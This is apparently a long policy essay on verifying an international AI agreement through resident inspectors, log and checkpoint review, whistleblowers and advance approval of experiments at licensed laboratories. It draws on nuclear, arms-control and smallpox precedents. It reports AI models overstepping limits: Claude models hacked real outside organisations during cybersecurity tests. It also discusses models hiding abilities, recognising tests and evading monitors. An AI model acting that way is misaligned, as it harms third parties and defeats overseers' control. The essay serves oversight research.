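The longest record comes from American nuclear power stations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting inspectors at plants as a trial in 1974, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. It now has 119 at 57 locations, about 4% of its staff, according to its *Benchmarking*. The comparison with treaty inspections is loose, because these inspectors check safety and most plant operators aren't trying to deceive them, but no other programme offers as much evidence on what happens when inspectors stay for years.

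It is hard to establish whether residents find more than visiting inspectors, because every operating nuclear plant has residents and there are no plants without them for comparison. The closest thing to an experiment came in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic led residents to go to their plants less often and follow operating data and daily meetings from home. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) found that inspectors still completed nearly all their procedures that year, and that total inspection hours were similar to those of 2018. The audit could not determine whether inspectors had found less, because the NRC's reviews weren't detailed enough. Some people outside the agency feared losing chance observations and conversations in which plant workers raise concerns. An AI inspectorate would want these benefits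 most from residents, but the evidence for them is still mostly anecdotal.

There is firmer evidence that a resident inspector can see a problem and nothing happens. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. A report by GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, includes an image of the rust and acid on the lid as shown to the resident inspector during a shutdown in 2000. The plant went on running. According to CBS News' *Nuke Plant Risk Miscalculated?*, the auditors concluded that the NRC should have identified the corrosion but did not. An inspector at an AI facility could similarly look at the output of a dangerous experiment every day without understanding it.

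American nuclear plants have averaged about 70% fewer serious inspection findings since 2015 than in 2000–2014, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Emergency reactor shutdowns, which don't depend on anyone's judgement of the operator, have also roughly halved, so most of the improvement is probably due to safer plants rather than more lenient inspectors.

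In March 2026 the commission used this record to justify cutting its routine inspection hours by 38%, which would take a typical site from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. It kept at least two resident inspectors at each plant (NRC, 2026). While the cuts were still a proposal, Nilsen wrote for CNN that they would let the industry police itself more. An AI inspectorate should be slower to reduce inspections after a few years without known problems, because a laboratory that hides its violations well will also have a clean record.

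Regulatory capture occurs when inspectors or their agency come to serve the industry they oversee. The NRC tries to prevent it by limiting residents to seven years at a plant. It also discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships, according to the NRC (2022). When the limit was five years, GAO agreed in *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) that relocation helps inspectors stay objective, but warned that experienced inspectors might resign because moving cost them money.

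The NRC has since loosened the rule because of staffing pressure. In 2024 it allowed repeat tours at the same plant, even consecutive ones, while formally keeping the seven-year limit. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reviewed a complaint about an inspector who had finished a tour, worked for several years on matters involving the same company, and then taken a post at its neighbouring plant. It found no breach of policy but called the guidance inconsistent.

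Other American agencies worry less about long postings compromising inspectors' objectivity. Most of the Energy Department's site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its tour limit in 2022. Neither reported concerns about objectivity when the NRC asked. But both had trouble filling posts, and a staff shortage gives an agency a reason not to look for a problem that would force it to move people.

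Tour limits also don't prevent capture at headquarters. In August 2019, at a closed meeting, industry representatives asked NRC managers to stop a series of fire-hazard tests, and a manager stopped them the same day. The inspector general found that the NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000. A licensed laboratory's owners would have far more influence than those representatives had, because the government responsible for the laboratory may also help fund the inspectorate.

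Capture was hardly an issue at Votkinsk, because the inspectors worked for the rival government and their team leaders changed every month or two. One commander told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical". A mixed team would give an international body some of that scepticism. The MIRI draft already requires approval from one American and one Chinese inspector on site, and two inspectors from rival states are less likely to both become lenient with an operator.

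### Who inspects whom, and for what pay

In past treaties, the type of inspector mostly depended on the number of members. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Institutions such as the IAEA supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time in treaties with many members, compared with 4.9% in two-state treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

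The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and some of its groups are tiny. The 4.9% of two-party mechanisms must be fewer than five cases, so reclassifying a few could change the ratios a lot. The gap in remote monitoring may also reflect what the inspectors were watching. Cameras work well in a store of nuclear material, where nothing should move. States that inspect each other can also use plenty of equipment when it suits them, such as the 28 cameras at Votkinsk.

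Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and have inspectors follow up anomalies. That makes sense for thousands of ordinary data centres. The case for resident inspectors is stronger at a handful of licensed laboratories, because remote monitoring can show that a permitted type of work is going on but reveals little about its purpose, and posting people to a few sites is affordable.

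Finding those people will be harder. The same analysis estimates that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical weapons inspectors have few private employers to choose from, but anyone able to judge a training run could apply for a job at the laboratory they inspect.

Resident engineers' salaries would be small compared with the cost of the hardware. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost over $300 million, and twelve engineers paid $1 million each would add about 4% of that a year. The bigger obstacle may be an international organisation's pay scale, because colleagues earning $100,000 would resent the newcomers and member states would have to approve the budget.

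Former AI engineers would also bring conflicts of interest. The NRC bars some employees from owning shares in certain nuclear companies, and 11 of them recently reported owning such shares. They had to sell, though the inspector general found no evidence that they had taken a substantial part in matters affecting those companies or gained much from the shares. Recruits from AI companies might hold shares worth many years of an inspector's salary. Making them sell, and barring them from working for a laboratory for some years after inspecting it, would protect the inspectorate's reputation but shrink an already small pool of applicants.

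Resident inspectors' knowledge would also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a resident on a seven-year tour would see at least three cycles. They also note that the OPCW loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. An AI inspectorate could move inspectors between laboratories about every two years, with periods in its own research group, and let good ones stay for as long as they like.

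### Are people enough without new technology?

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could verify limits on AI development now by putting human inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They call this method whole-lab inspection. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and their paper appeared a week after the AI workers' statement of July 2026.

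The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres. They could also read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, according to Choussat and Khoja, so giving inspectors access would mostly mean setting permissions. Inspectors could then start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each is for. They could limit how long AI agents work alone, monitor how much compute the company uses to run its own models internally, and stop AI systems from launching training runs themselves.

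This goes much further than Votkinsk, where the inspectors never got past the fence. It would also detect things that a power meter can't, such as a team discussing how to describe a forbidden project in harmless terms. Choussat and Khoja accept that rivals would learn trade secrets this way, but argue that states can already steal most of them.

One difficulty for resident inspectors is the volume of logs they would have to read. Suppose that 100 researchers each direct 20 AI agents, and each agent produces 100 pages of logs a day. If one inspector can read 300 pages a day, reading all 200,000 pages would take 667 inspectors. Five inspectors reading at random would cover 0.75%. If a violation left 100 revealing pages in one day's logs, they would have a 53% chance of opening at least one, but they would also have to recognise it.

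Choussat and Khoja answer that AI can help inspectors, who might direct the company's own agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the records and report anything suspicious. This would probably work well against a careless operator, but a determined one could tamper with its own agents. Inspectors would therefore need a model they control, running on machines they trust, and would have to test it by planting fake violations in the records. This would require a fair amount of new technology, although the proposal claims to need none. Starting with the largest jobs is more robust, but it would miss a small experiment that produced a better training method.

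The records are another weak point, because the operator runs the systems that produce them. Choussat and Khoja compare what inspectors would see to what a company's chief information security officer sees, but staff don't usually conspire to deceive their own security chief. A government could keep two sets of logs and show inspectors only one. Commitments, taps and replays would make that much harder, and a resident inspector could help by picking a job from the log, walking to the rack and checking that the job is running there.

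Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand for more than two decades. The INF record supports their argument only in part. Until the scanner arrived, inspectors kept the treaty working with tape measures and the right to open eight canisters a year. But the Americans still insisted on a machine to tell the permitted missile type from the banned one, even though a missile is far easier to identify than an experiment.

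Military laboratories are even harder to inspect, because no defence ministry is likely to let a rival read its messages, and a government could move its best work to a classified site. Choussat and Khoja reply that records of chip production and sales, satellite images and electricity use would reveal large projects. If a country refused access, they argue, others could slow it down with export controls or sabotage. Those measures would punish a refusal, but inspectors would still know nothing about what went on inside. A simpler rule for licensed laboratories is to refuse a licence to any site that can't admit inspectors.

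The claim that human inspectors are enough is therefore strongest for a commercial company whose government wants the agreement to work, and weakest for a state that has decided to cheat. Choussat and Khoja themselves expect inspectors to give the two countries time, perhaps many years, to develop better tools. Inspectors are a sensible way to start quickly, because an inspectorate could send people within months, while replay servers and secure taps still need testing.

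### A day at the licensed laboratory

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works around 1,700 of them. Keeping a pair of inspectors from rival states on duty at all times would take ten, plus a few specialists. The day described next is hypothetical. It is day 12 of the 30-day deception experiment on 256 chips, the main training is over, and the operator has declared that most of the racks are switched off.

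At eight in the morning, two inspectors take over from the night shift. They see in the log that one sealed-off rack drew power from 2:10 to 2:50. They ask the operator, who says that a technician was testing a new power supply. They check the repair ticket and the camera recording, inspect the seal and find the technician before he goes home. This takes an hour. Visiting inspectors might have come across those 40 minutes weeks later, as an unexplained figure in the monthly accounts, when nobody remembered that night.

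Next they walk through the hall with a list of 20 randomly chosen serial numbers. One chip has been replaced, and the new one matches an entry the operator posted the previous evening. At eleven they sit in on the research team's weekly meeting. They mostly listen, and one of them notes that two researchers keep mentioning a follow-up study that no declaration covers. It may be only an idea, so she asks about it afterwards.

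The inspectors spend the afternoon on activity logs. Their software has flagged a tool that the declaration doesn't list, a search engine for the laboratory's own documents. The researcher who added it says it is harmless and saves time. She may well be right, but the inspectors have no authority to widen a licence, so they stop the tests that use the tool and send the question to the reviewers.

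At five the inspectors draw the random numbers for the week's replay, with each side contributing half, and take the request to the replay room. Before the next shift arrives at eight, they write up the day with the operator's representative and print two originals, one for each side. INF inspectors wrote their reports the same way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

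### Interviews and whistleblowers

The two researchers at the meeting revealed information by accident, but others may want to disclose what they know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats interviews and whistleblower programmes as separate layers of verification, alongside national intelligence, and notes that they need little preparation. All of them rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet.

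Employees can report a false declaration only if they know what it says. Baker and his co-authors therefore suggest letting staff see some of their employer's claims in confidence and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. Anonymous channels and cash rewards could also encourage reporting. Inspectors would ask only a narrow list of agreed questions, so that they don't collect unrelated secrets. They could ask several people the same questions separately and compare the answers, since colleagues who have agreed on a story may not have agreed on its details.

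The chance that an insider reports a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each of n insiders who know has an independent chance p of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, of whom 85 were core contributors. If p were 1%, a figure made up for illustration, the chance of a report would be 94% if all 287 knew about the violation, 57% if only the core contributors did, and just under 10% if only ten people did.

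It is generous to assume that staff would decide independently of one another whether to report cheating. A government that planned to cheat would choose people it trusted, watch them closely and keep the group small, and one arrest would frighten them all. Fear can spread even in an ordinary company. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent the nuclear firm Holtec a "chilling effect letter" after finding a "chilled work environment", its term for a workplace where people hesitate to raise safety concerns (NRC, 2026). Holtec's staff could complain to their own government, whereas an engineer at a state laboratory who talks to a foreign inspector might be charged with espionage.

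The licence could reduce that risk by giving every employee, including cleaners and electricians, a short private meeting with a resident each month, so that nobody attracts attention by going. National law would also have to make reports to the inspectorate legal. Residents who never speak to anyone alone will hear only what the operator wants them to hear, so the INF rules would be a bad model. Under those rules, Soviet inspectors in Utah had escorts at every event and could not visit private homes.

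Automation weakens all of this, because a prohibited project needs fewer human accomplices as AI agents take over engineering work. Baker and his co-authors nevertheless expect that some people will remain to run the organisation, maintain the data centres and oversee the AI. They also raise the possibility of requiring these agents to refuse prohibited work and report it. An operator could train that behaviour out, but whoever did the training could disclose it. At a laboratory that deliberately builds deceptive models, inspectors would also have to find out which model sent a report before relying on it.

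## Telling permitted experiments from prohibited ones

After a replay confirms which model, data and code the chips used, inspectors still have to decide whether the licence allowed that work. A computer can check some rules, such as a limit on the size of a model. But a licence to study autonomous AI would also limit what the work is for and what the model learns to do, and there is no standard test for either.

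Conditions of quantity set numerical limits, such as a FLOP budget or a maximum model size. Conditions of content concern the purpose of an experiment, the abilities the model gains, how independently it works, which tools it has and whether it has any connection to the outside world. The table applies both kinds of condition to the deception experiment on 256 chips, using invented limits.

| Condition | Example of a limit | Evidence | What stays uncertain |
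|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10²³ FLOP | Replay; chip and power records | The margin of error in the accounts |
| Model size | 70 billion weights | The checkpoint file | Very little |
| Isolation | No link out of the hall | Cabling; traffic records; a test connection | Whether a link existed between checks |
| Tools | A program for running code and a simulated mailbox | Activity logs; the software's settings | What a model can do by combining permitted tools |
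| Autonomy | Four hours of work between human approvals | Time-stamped logs | Whether anyone thought about the approvals |
| Capability gained | A maximum score on AI research tasks | Tests of saved checkpoints | Whether the tests brought out everything the model can do |
| Purpose | Testing whether monitors detect a concealed goal | Plans, code, data, interviews, results | What the researchers intended |

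Model size is the easiest to check, since inspectors can count the weights in the file. Computation takes more care because the licence has to define which training counts towards the total. Under a limit of 10²³ FLOP, a laboratory could train the same checkpoint further in five approved experiments of 8 × 10²² FLOP each. Every experiment would be within the limit, but the model would have received four times the limit in total. Counting all training since the original checkpoint is safer, because the model keeps what it learned in earlier experiments.

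Isolation, tools and autonomy are conditions on an experiment's content, but they are still factual matters that an inspector can verify by checking at the right moment. For example, a log can show that a researcher approved an agent's plan at 14:05, and also that the researcher approved 400 plans that afternoon, one every 36 seconds, which is too fast for adequate supervision.

Inspectors can't observe a purpose, but they can ask whether the work fits the declared one. The deception experiment set aside 10²² FLOP for testing the monitors. If the laboratory trains the model and never runs those tests, the declared purpose becomes doubtful. The training data can also raise doubts, for example if 30% of the text is programming exercises. The researchers might reply that a model needs some skill before it has anything worth concealing. That is a fair answer, but inspectors can still ask why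 teaching that skill takes 57 billion tokens.

### Milligrams in South Korea

South Korean scientists carried out experiments that the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, didn't know about for years, even though the research sites were under its safeguards. The quantities of nuclear material were tiny, and the problem was entirely what kind of experiments they were. The IAEA's director general reported the facts to the agency's board in November 2004.

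In early 2000, a small group at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon used lasers to enrich uranium in three experiments. They produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of 10.2% uranium-235 and a peak of 77%. Natural uranium contains 0.7%, fuel for most power stations 3% to 5%, and material for bombs usually about 90%. The uranium came from a batch of roughly 150 kg of metal that South Korea had made in the 1980s and never declared. In 1982, scientists in Seoul had also separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium from 2.5 kg of depleted uranium irradiated in a research reactor.

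South Korea disclosed the laser experiments because the rules on declarations changed. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004 and required the government to declare more of its nuclear research. While preparing the first declaration, officials learned of the experiments, and they told the IAEA in August, more than four years after the experiments took place. South Korea had earlier refused to let inspectors visit the laser laboratory. The IAEA also found traces of plutonium in samples that inspectors took in 1997 from shielded rooms at the Seoul reactor, but South Korea acknowledged the plutonium experiment only in 2004, 22 years after it took place.

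The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The director general judged that the quantities were not significant, but that the nature of the work and the failure to report it on time were of serious concern. He had no indication that the experiments had continued. The board shared his concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. In 2008 the agency concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

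No material balance would have detected any of this, because the enriched uranium contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the IAEA's significant quantity. A millionth of the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 performs in about 40 minutes.

The IAEA's verdict is a sensible model for judging a licensed laboratory in one respect, because it treated the type of work and the failure to report it as separate from the amount of material involved. But the comparison probably understates the danger for AI. South Korea would have had to repeat its laser experiment on an industrial scale to make a bomb, whereas a successful small experiment in AI may need only one large run afterwards. Punishing every small breach harshly would also discourage reporting, since scientists who expect severe punishment for a 40-minute mistake will keep quiet about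 it, and South Korea reported the enrichment itself.

### Environmental sampling and saved checkpoints

Inspectors found the Seoul traces through environmental sampling, which the IAEA adopted in the 1990s after it discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them. An inspector wipes a bench or a ventilation grille with a cotton cloth and seals it in a bag. A specialist laboratory then searches the cloth for particles and measures the isotopes in single grains. A grain of uranium a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about ten trillionths of a gram, but its isotopes can show that it has been enriched or has been in a reactor. Removing every such grain from a building is extremely difficult.

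Inspectors learn less from samples about who did the work and when. In 2003, swipe samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA later found that most of it had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. So a trace gives inspectors a good reason to ask questions, but they still need to check the answers.

Inspectors might be able to detect undeclared training by testing a model's saved checkpoints. Training changes the model's weights, and a model that has learned to plan a week of research will keep that ability in every later copy. Inspectors could give each checkpoint the same tasks and plot the scores. A sudden jump between two checkpoints that the declared data doesn't explain could be evidence of undeclared training, just as an unexpected particle on a swipe cloth can be evidence of undeclared nuclear work.

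Testing all 95 checkpoints in the example would take only about 3% as much computation as the training did. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a 70-billion-weight model uses 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on a task of a million tokens. Giving 200 such tasks to every checkpoint would take 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The big difference is that dust settles whether or not anyone wants it to, while a checkpoint exists only if the operator saves it, and deleting it leaves no residue. Checkpoint testing therefore can't reveal a model that nobody saved, but it can check declared training, where the licence can require copies at fixed intervals and commitments can tie each copy to the record.

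A second weakness is that tests can't prove a checkpoint is unable to do a forbidden task. Completing the task is solid evidence that it can, but a checkpoint that fails might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a study from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

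Inspectors would also have to repeat their tests, because a model doesn't do the same thing every time. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have needed 13 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Even 43 clean runs would have shown only that the model misbehaves in at most 6.7% of runs, at 95% confidence.

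### What outside reviewers can establish today

Reviewers already try to judge what AI laboratories' models can do and how dangerous they are, and METR has gone further than most. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its first review of several companies at once as a pilot. That review covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and has not always agreed with them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research.

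METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report for a review published on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions.

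Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

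Reading a report in this way can expose a gap in the argument but would probably miss a false statement of fact. An inspectorate could review applications for experiments in the same way, without giving the operator a veto. An argument like Anthropic's would be less convincing there, because a licensed laboratory might be allowed to study models that are more capable or deliberately misaligned.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, published on 5 November, but the result was still uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. This limits what the public can learn, but the reviewers had seen the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's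 own researchers were also quite unsure what to make of it.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. They were therefore uncertain about what an inspector would most want to know, which is whether the models had crossed the threshold.

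Suppose that crossing such a threshold broke a licence. If inspectors had to prove the crossing, the laboratory could carry on for months while experts argued. A rule that made the laboratory show it was still below the threshold would force it to stop until it could do so, possibly unnecessarily. This second rule suits a place that does otherwise prohibited research, and it gives the operator a reason to invest in better tests. The inspectorate would also have to set the threshold. Anthropic sets its own and updated the one for automated AI research between its last two risk reports. That is reasonable for a company's internal policy, but a licence condition would be meaningless if the licensee could change it.

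### When the operator does not know

An operator can also break a condition in good faith. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a misconfiguration had connected some of its cybersecurity tests to the internet. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In four incidents, a Claude model broke into the systems of a real outside organisation.

Finding the incidents took several attempts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts:

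1. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have had internet access. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July.
2. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.
3. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

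If the January test had taken place at a licensed laboratory, the operator would have declared in good faith that the model was isolated, and the declaration would have been wrong for about seven months. Interviews with staff wouldn't have exposed the error, because nobody was hiding anything. Preparing records for an outsider helped reveal it, which is an argument for inspections even where everyone is honest.

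The first search covered only 0.03% as many transcripts as the last, and it covered the ones where the company expected trouble. Inspectors should therefore choose for themselves which records to examine. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so an inspector should look at the working setup and not rely on the partner's description. Before each run, somebody could try to reach an outside address from inside the hall, which takes a few seconds. A continuous record of network traffic would cover the time between these checks.

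In the British tests, by contrast, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. No isolation condition failed, but the model still took actions that nobody had authorised. A licence that allows a model internet access would also need to limit what the model may do with it, and to require logs that show when the model exceeds that limit.

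### Approving each experiment in advance

Since an experiment's results are so hard to interpret afterwards, it makes sense to settle as much as possible before it starts. The World Health Organization (WHO) has done this for decades with variola, the virus that causes smallpox. After the disease was eradicated, countries agreed to keep the virus at only two laboratories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a Russian centre called VECTOR near Novosibirsk. Neither may begin a study with the live virus until WHO has officially approved it, according to *Are We Prepared in Case of a Possible Smallpox-Like Disease Emergence?*

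Since 1999 an advisory committee has overseen all research with live variola virus. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) explains the procedure. A laboratory submits a proposal, and either the whole committee or a technical subcommittee with poxvirus experts debates it. WHO then refuses permission or grants it for a defined period and purpose. The laboratories report their results at the committee's annual meeting and can ask for more time to finish.

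The report of the November 2021 meeting, WHO (2022), shows how closely the committee reviews research. It lists 12 approved projects for that year, seven at CDC and five at VECTOR. One CDC project, on whether mice could stand in for human patients, received only partial approval in 2019 and further approval a year later. The researchers went back to the committee when they wanted to try another strain of mouse or extend a drug treatment from 14 days to 21. CDC also reported using the virus 28 times, 25 of them in work on antibody treatments. After a freezer failed in April 2021, CDC told WHO in writing that it had moved the samples.

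The committee also encourages researchers to work with something less dangerous first. VECTOR had tested 400 chemical compounds on related viruses and picked 15 that looked promising enough to try on smallpox. An AI inspectorate could apply the same rule by asking a laboratory to run its experiment on a weak model first, and approving a strong model only for questions the weak one can't answer. The rule would work less well for AI, because results from a weak model may not hold for a strong one. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own risk assessment is that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

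WHO's inspections are a weaker part of the system. Every two years, independent experts are supposed to check that storage and research at both laboratories meet the highest standards of safety and security, and WHO publishes redacted reports. In the spring of 2026, a team reviewed documents, toured the CDC laboratory and talked to staff. According to WHO's summary, the team found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for an action plan. The schedule has slipped, partly because of the pandemic. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023.

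WHO inspectors usually visit a smallpox laboratory after it has shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance, so that they can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. They can examine air filters then, but they can't easily tell whether an experiment matches its approval. For that, WHO relies largely on reports from the two laboratories, both of which have permanent representatives on the committee. Smallpox research is therefore a good precedent for approving experiments but offers little help with verifying them. AI inspectors would also need replay and resident staff.

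Speed is another difficulty, because the committee can review a dozen projects at an annual meeting, while an AI laboratory may start hundreds of jobs a week. A standing panel could approve a programme of work once a year and rule on individual experiments within days. Resident inspectors could decide on small changes if the licence lists them in advance.

Approval of this kind can last a long time without settling the larger question. In 1996 WHO's member states endorsed destroying the remaining smallpox virus, and they have postponed it ever since. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, they agreed in 2024 to keep the virus for further research, with the next review planned for 2029 or sooner. Licensed AI laboratories might likewise keep operating after their original justification no longer applies, since there is usually another useful experiment to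 do.

The smallpox system also depends on the virus being hard to get elsewhere. Moss and Smith point out that scientists can now build poxviruses from synthetic DNA, and *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* describes how researchers have already recreated horsepox this way. An AI experiment may need even fewer resources than building a virus.

### Research that needs few chips

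Some of the most dangerous research would add very little to the compute accounts. A researcher with an idea for training models more efficiently can first test it on a very small model. Suppose each trial takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about seven hours on one H100. The 256 chips in the example could run a thousand such trials in a little over a day. Together the trials would use 10²² FLOP, but each would be far below the size at which the MIRI draft requires a report.

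One good idea can make training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual pace. After another improvement of that size, a model trained with 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP would be as able as one trained today at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The laboratory with 256 chips could train it in about 16 days, less than the spare time in its 30-day schedule.

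Inspectors could look for an improved training method by its effects. The MIRI draft treats an unfamiliar method in a mid-sized training run as a sign that somebody has done restricted research. Inspectors could also keep a reference curve of the scores that approved methods achieve at each level of computation. If a model trained with 8 × 10²² FLOP performs as well as others trained with three times as much, either the method has improved or the data are better than the declaration suggests, and either would be worth a visit. These checks work only after someone has used the improved method in a model that inspectors can test.

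Before that point, the evidence is mostly about people. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics, tracking their employment, and placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That seems a manageable number to track, and inspectors at a licensed laboratory would know every researcher by name. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary computers could be much harder to find.

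A licensed laboratory will sometimes discover a better method by accident. For example, a team trying to make a monitor use less compute may find that the same technique speeds up training in general. The draft would have each state set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries. A deadline would make the channel more useful, because inspectors could treat a discovery reported within, say, three days as an accident, seal the notes and decide who may see them. Inspectors who instead find the technique in the code four months later have a breach to investigate, even if nobody has run a large job with it.

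### Research done by AI agents

AI agents make small-scale research harder to supervise because they can do so much of it, and they do it through inference. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They considered this gap tolerable in August 2025 because models then didn't obviously seem capable of advancing such research much. METR's finding about Anthropic's July 2026 models suggests that the gap has become more serious. Scher and colleagues propose halting development before models can substantially advance such research, but a laboratory licensed to study autonomous AI can't avoid such models.

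Suppose 50 agents each design and run one small experiment an hour, day and night. They would complete 1,200 a day, or 36,000 over the 30-day licence. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each could check 48 in a working day, so keeping up would take 25 reviewers. Reviewing what the laboratory keeps is more practical. Most experiments will fail, and perhaps 40 changes will end up in the shared training code, few enough for two specialists to study each one properly. An important idea might still be recorded only in an agent's notes, so inspectors would want to search those too.

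Purpose also becomes harder to establish. A researcher may tell an agent to raise a monitor's detection rate, and the agent may do so by training a stronger model for the monitor. The training would breach the licence even though the instruction did not. Inspectors would find no incriminating message and no one who planned a violation. In the South Korean case, the IAEA held the state responsible for what its scientists had done without its knowledge. An AI licence should likewise hold the operator responsible for what its agents do, because otherwise a laboratory could use its own lack of supervision as an excuse.

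The licence can make some of these breaches less likely by restricting what agents can do. It might let them start jobs only within a series that the panel has approved, using a fixed share of the FLOP budget, and deny them permission to start training runs or change the list of tools. Inspectors could then check the permissions, which is far easier than judging 36,000 experiments. But these restrictions would hinder some research. A laboratory that studies how agents behave when they run their own projects needs to let some of them do so, and the panel would have to approve that freedom even though nobody can specify the results in advance.

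## Inspecting without exposing secrets

To judge whether an experiment fits its licence, inspectors may have to read the code, test the model and sit in on meetings. The same access would be useful to a spy, so even an honest operator has a good reason to keep inspectors away from some rooms and files, and a dishonest operator can use that reason as an excuse.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that a rival would exploit. For example, inspectors who count the missiles at a base also learn where the missiles are, which would help a rival destroy them. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely give the other enough access to check compliance.

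### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. The difficulty was underground explosions, which American scientists could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites each year, but the Soviet Union argued that each country's own instruments were enough.

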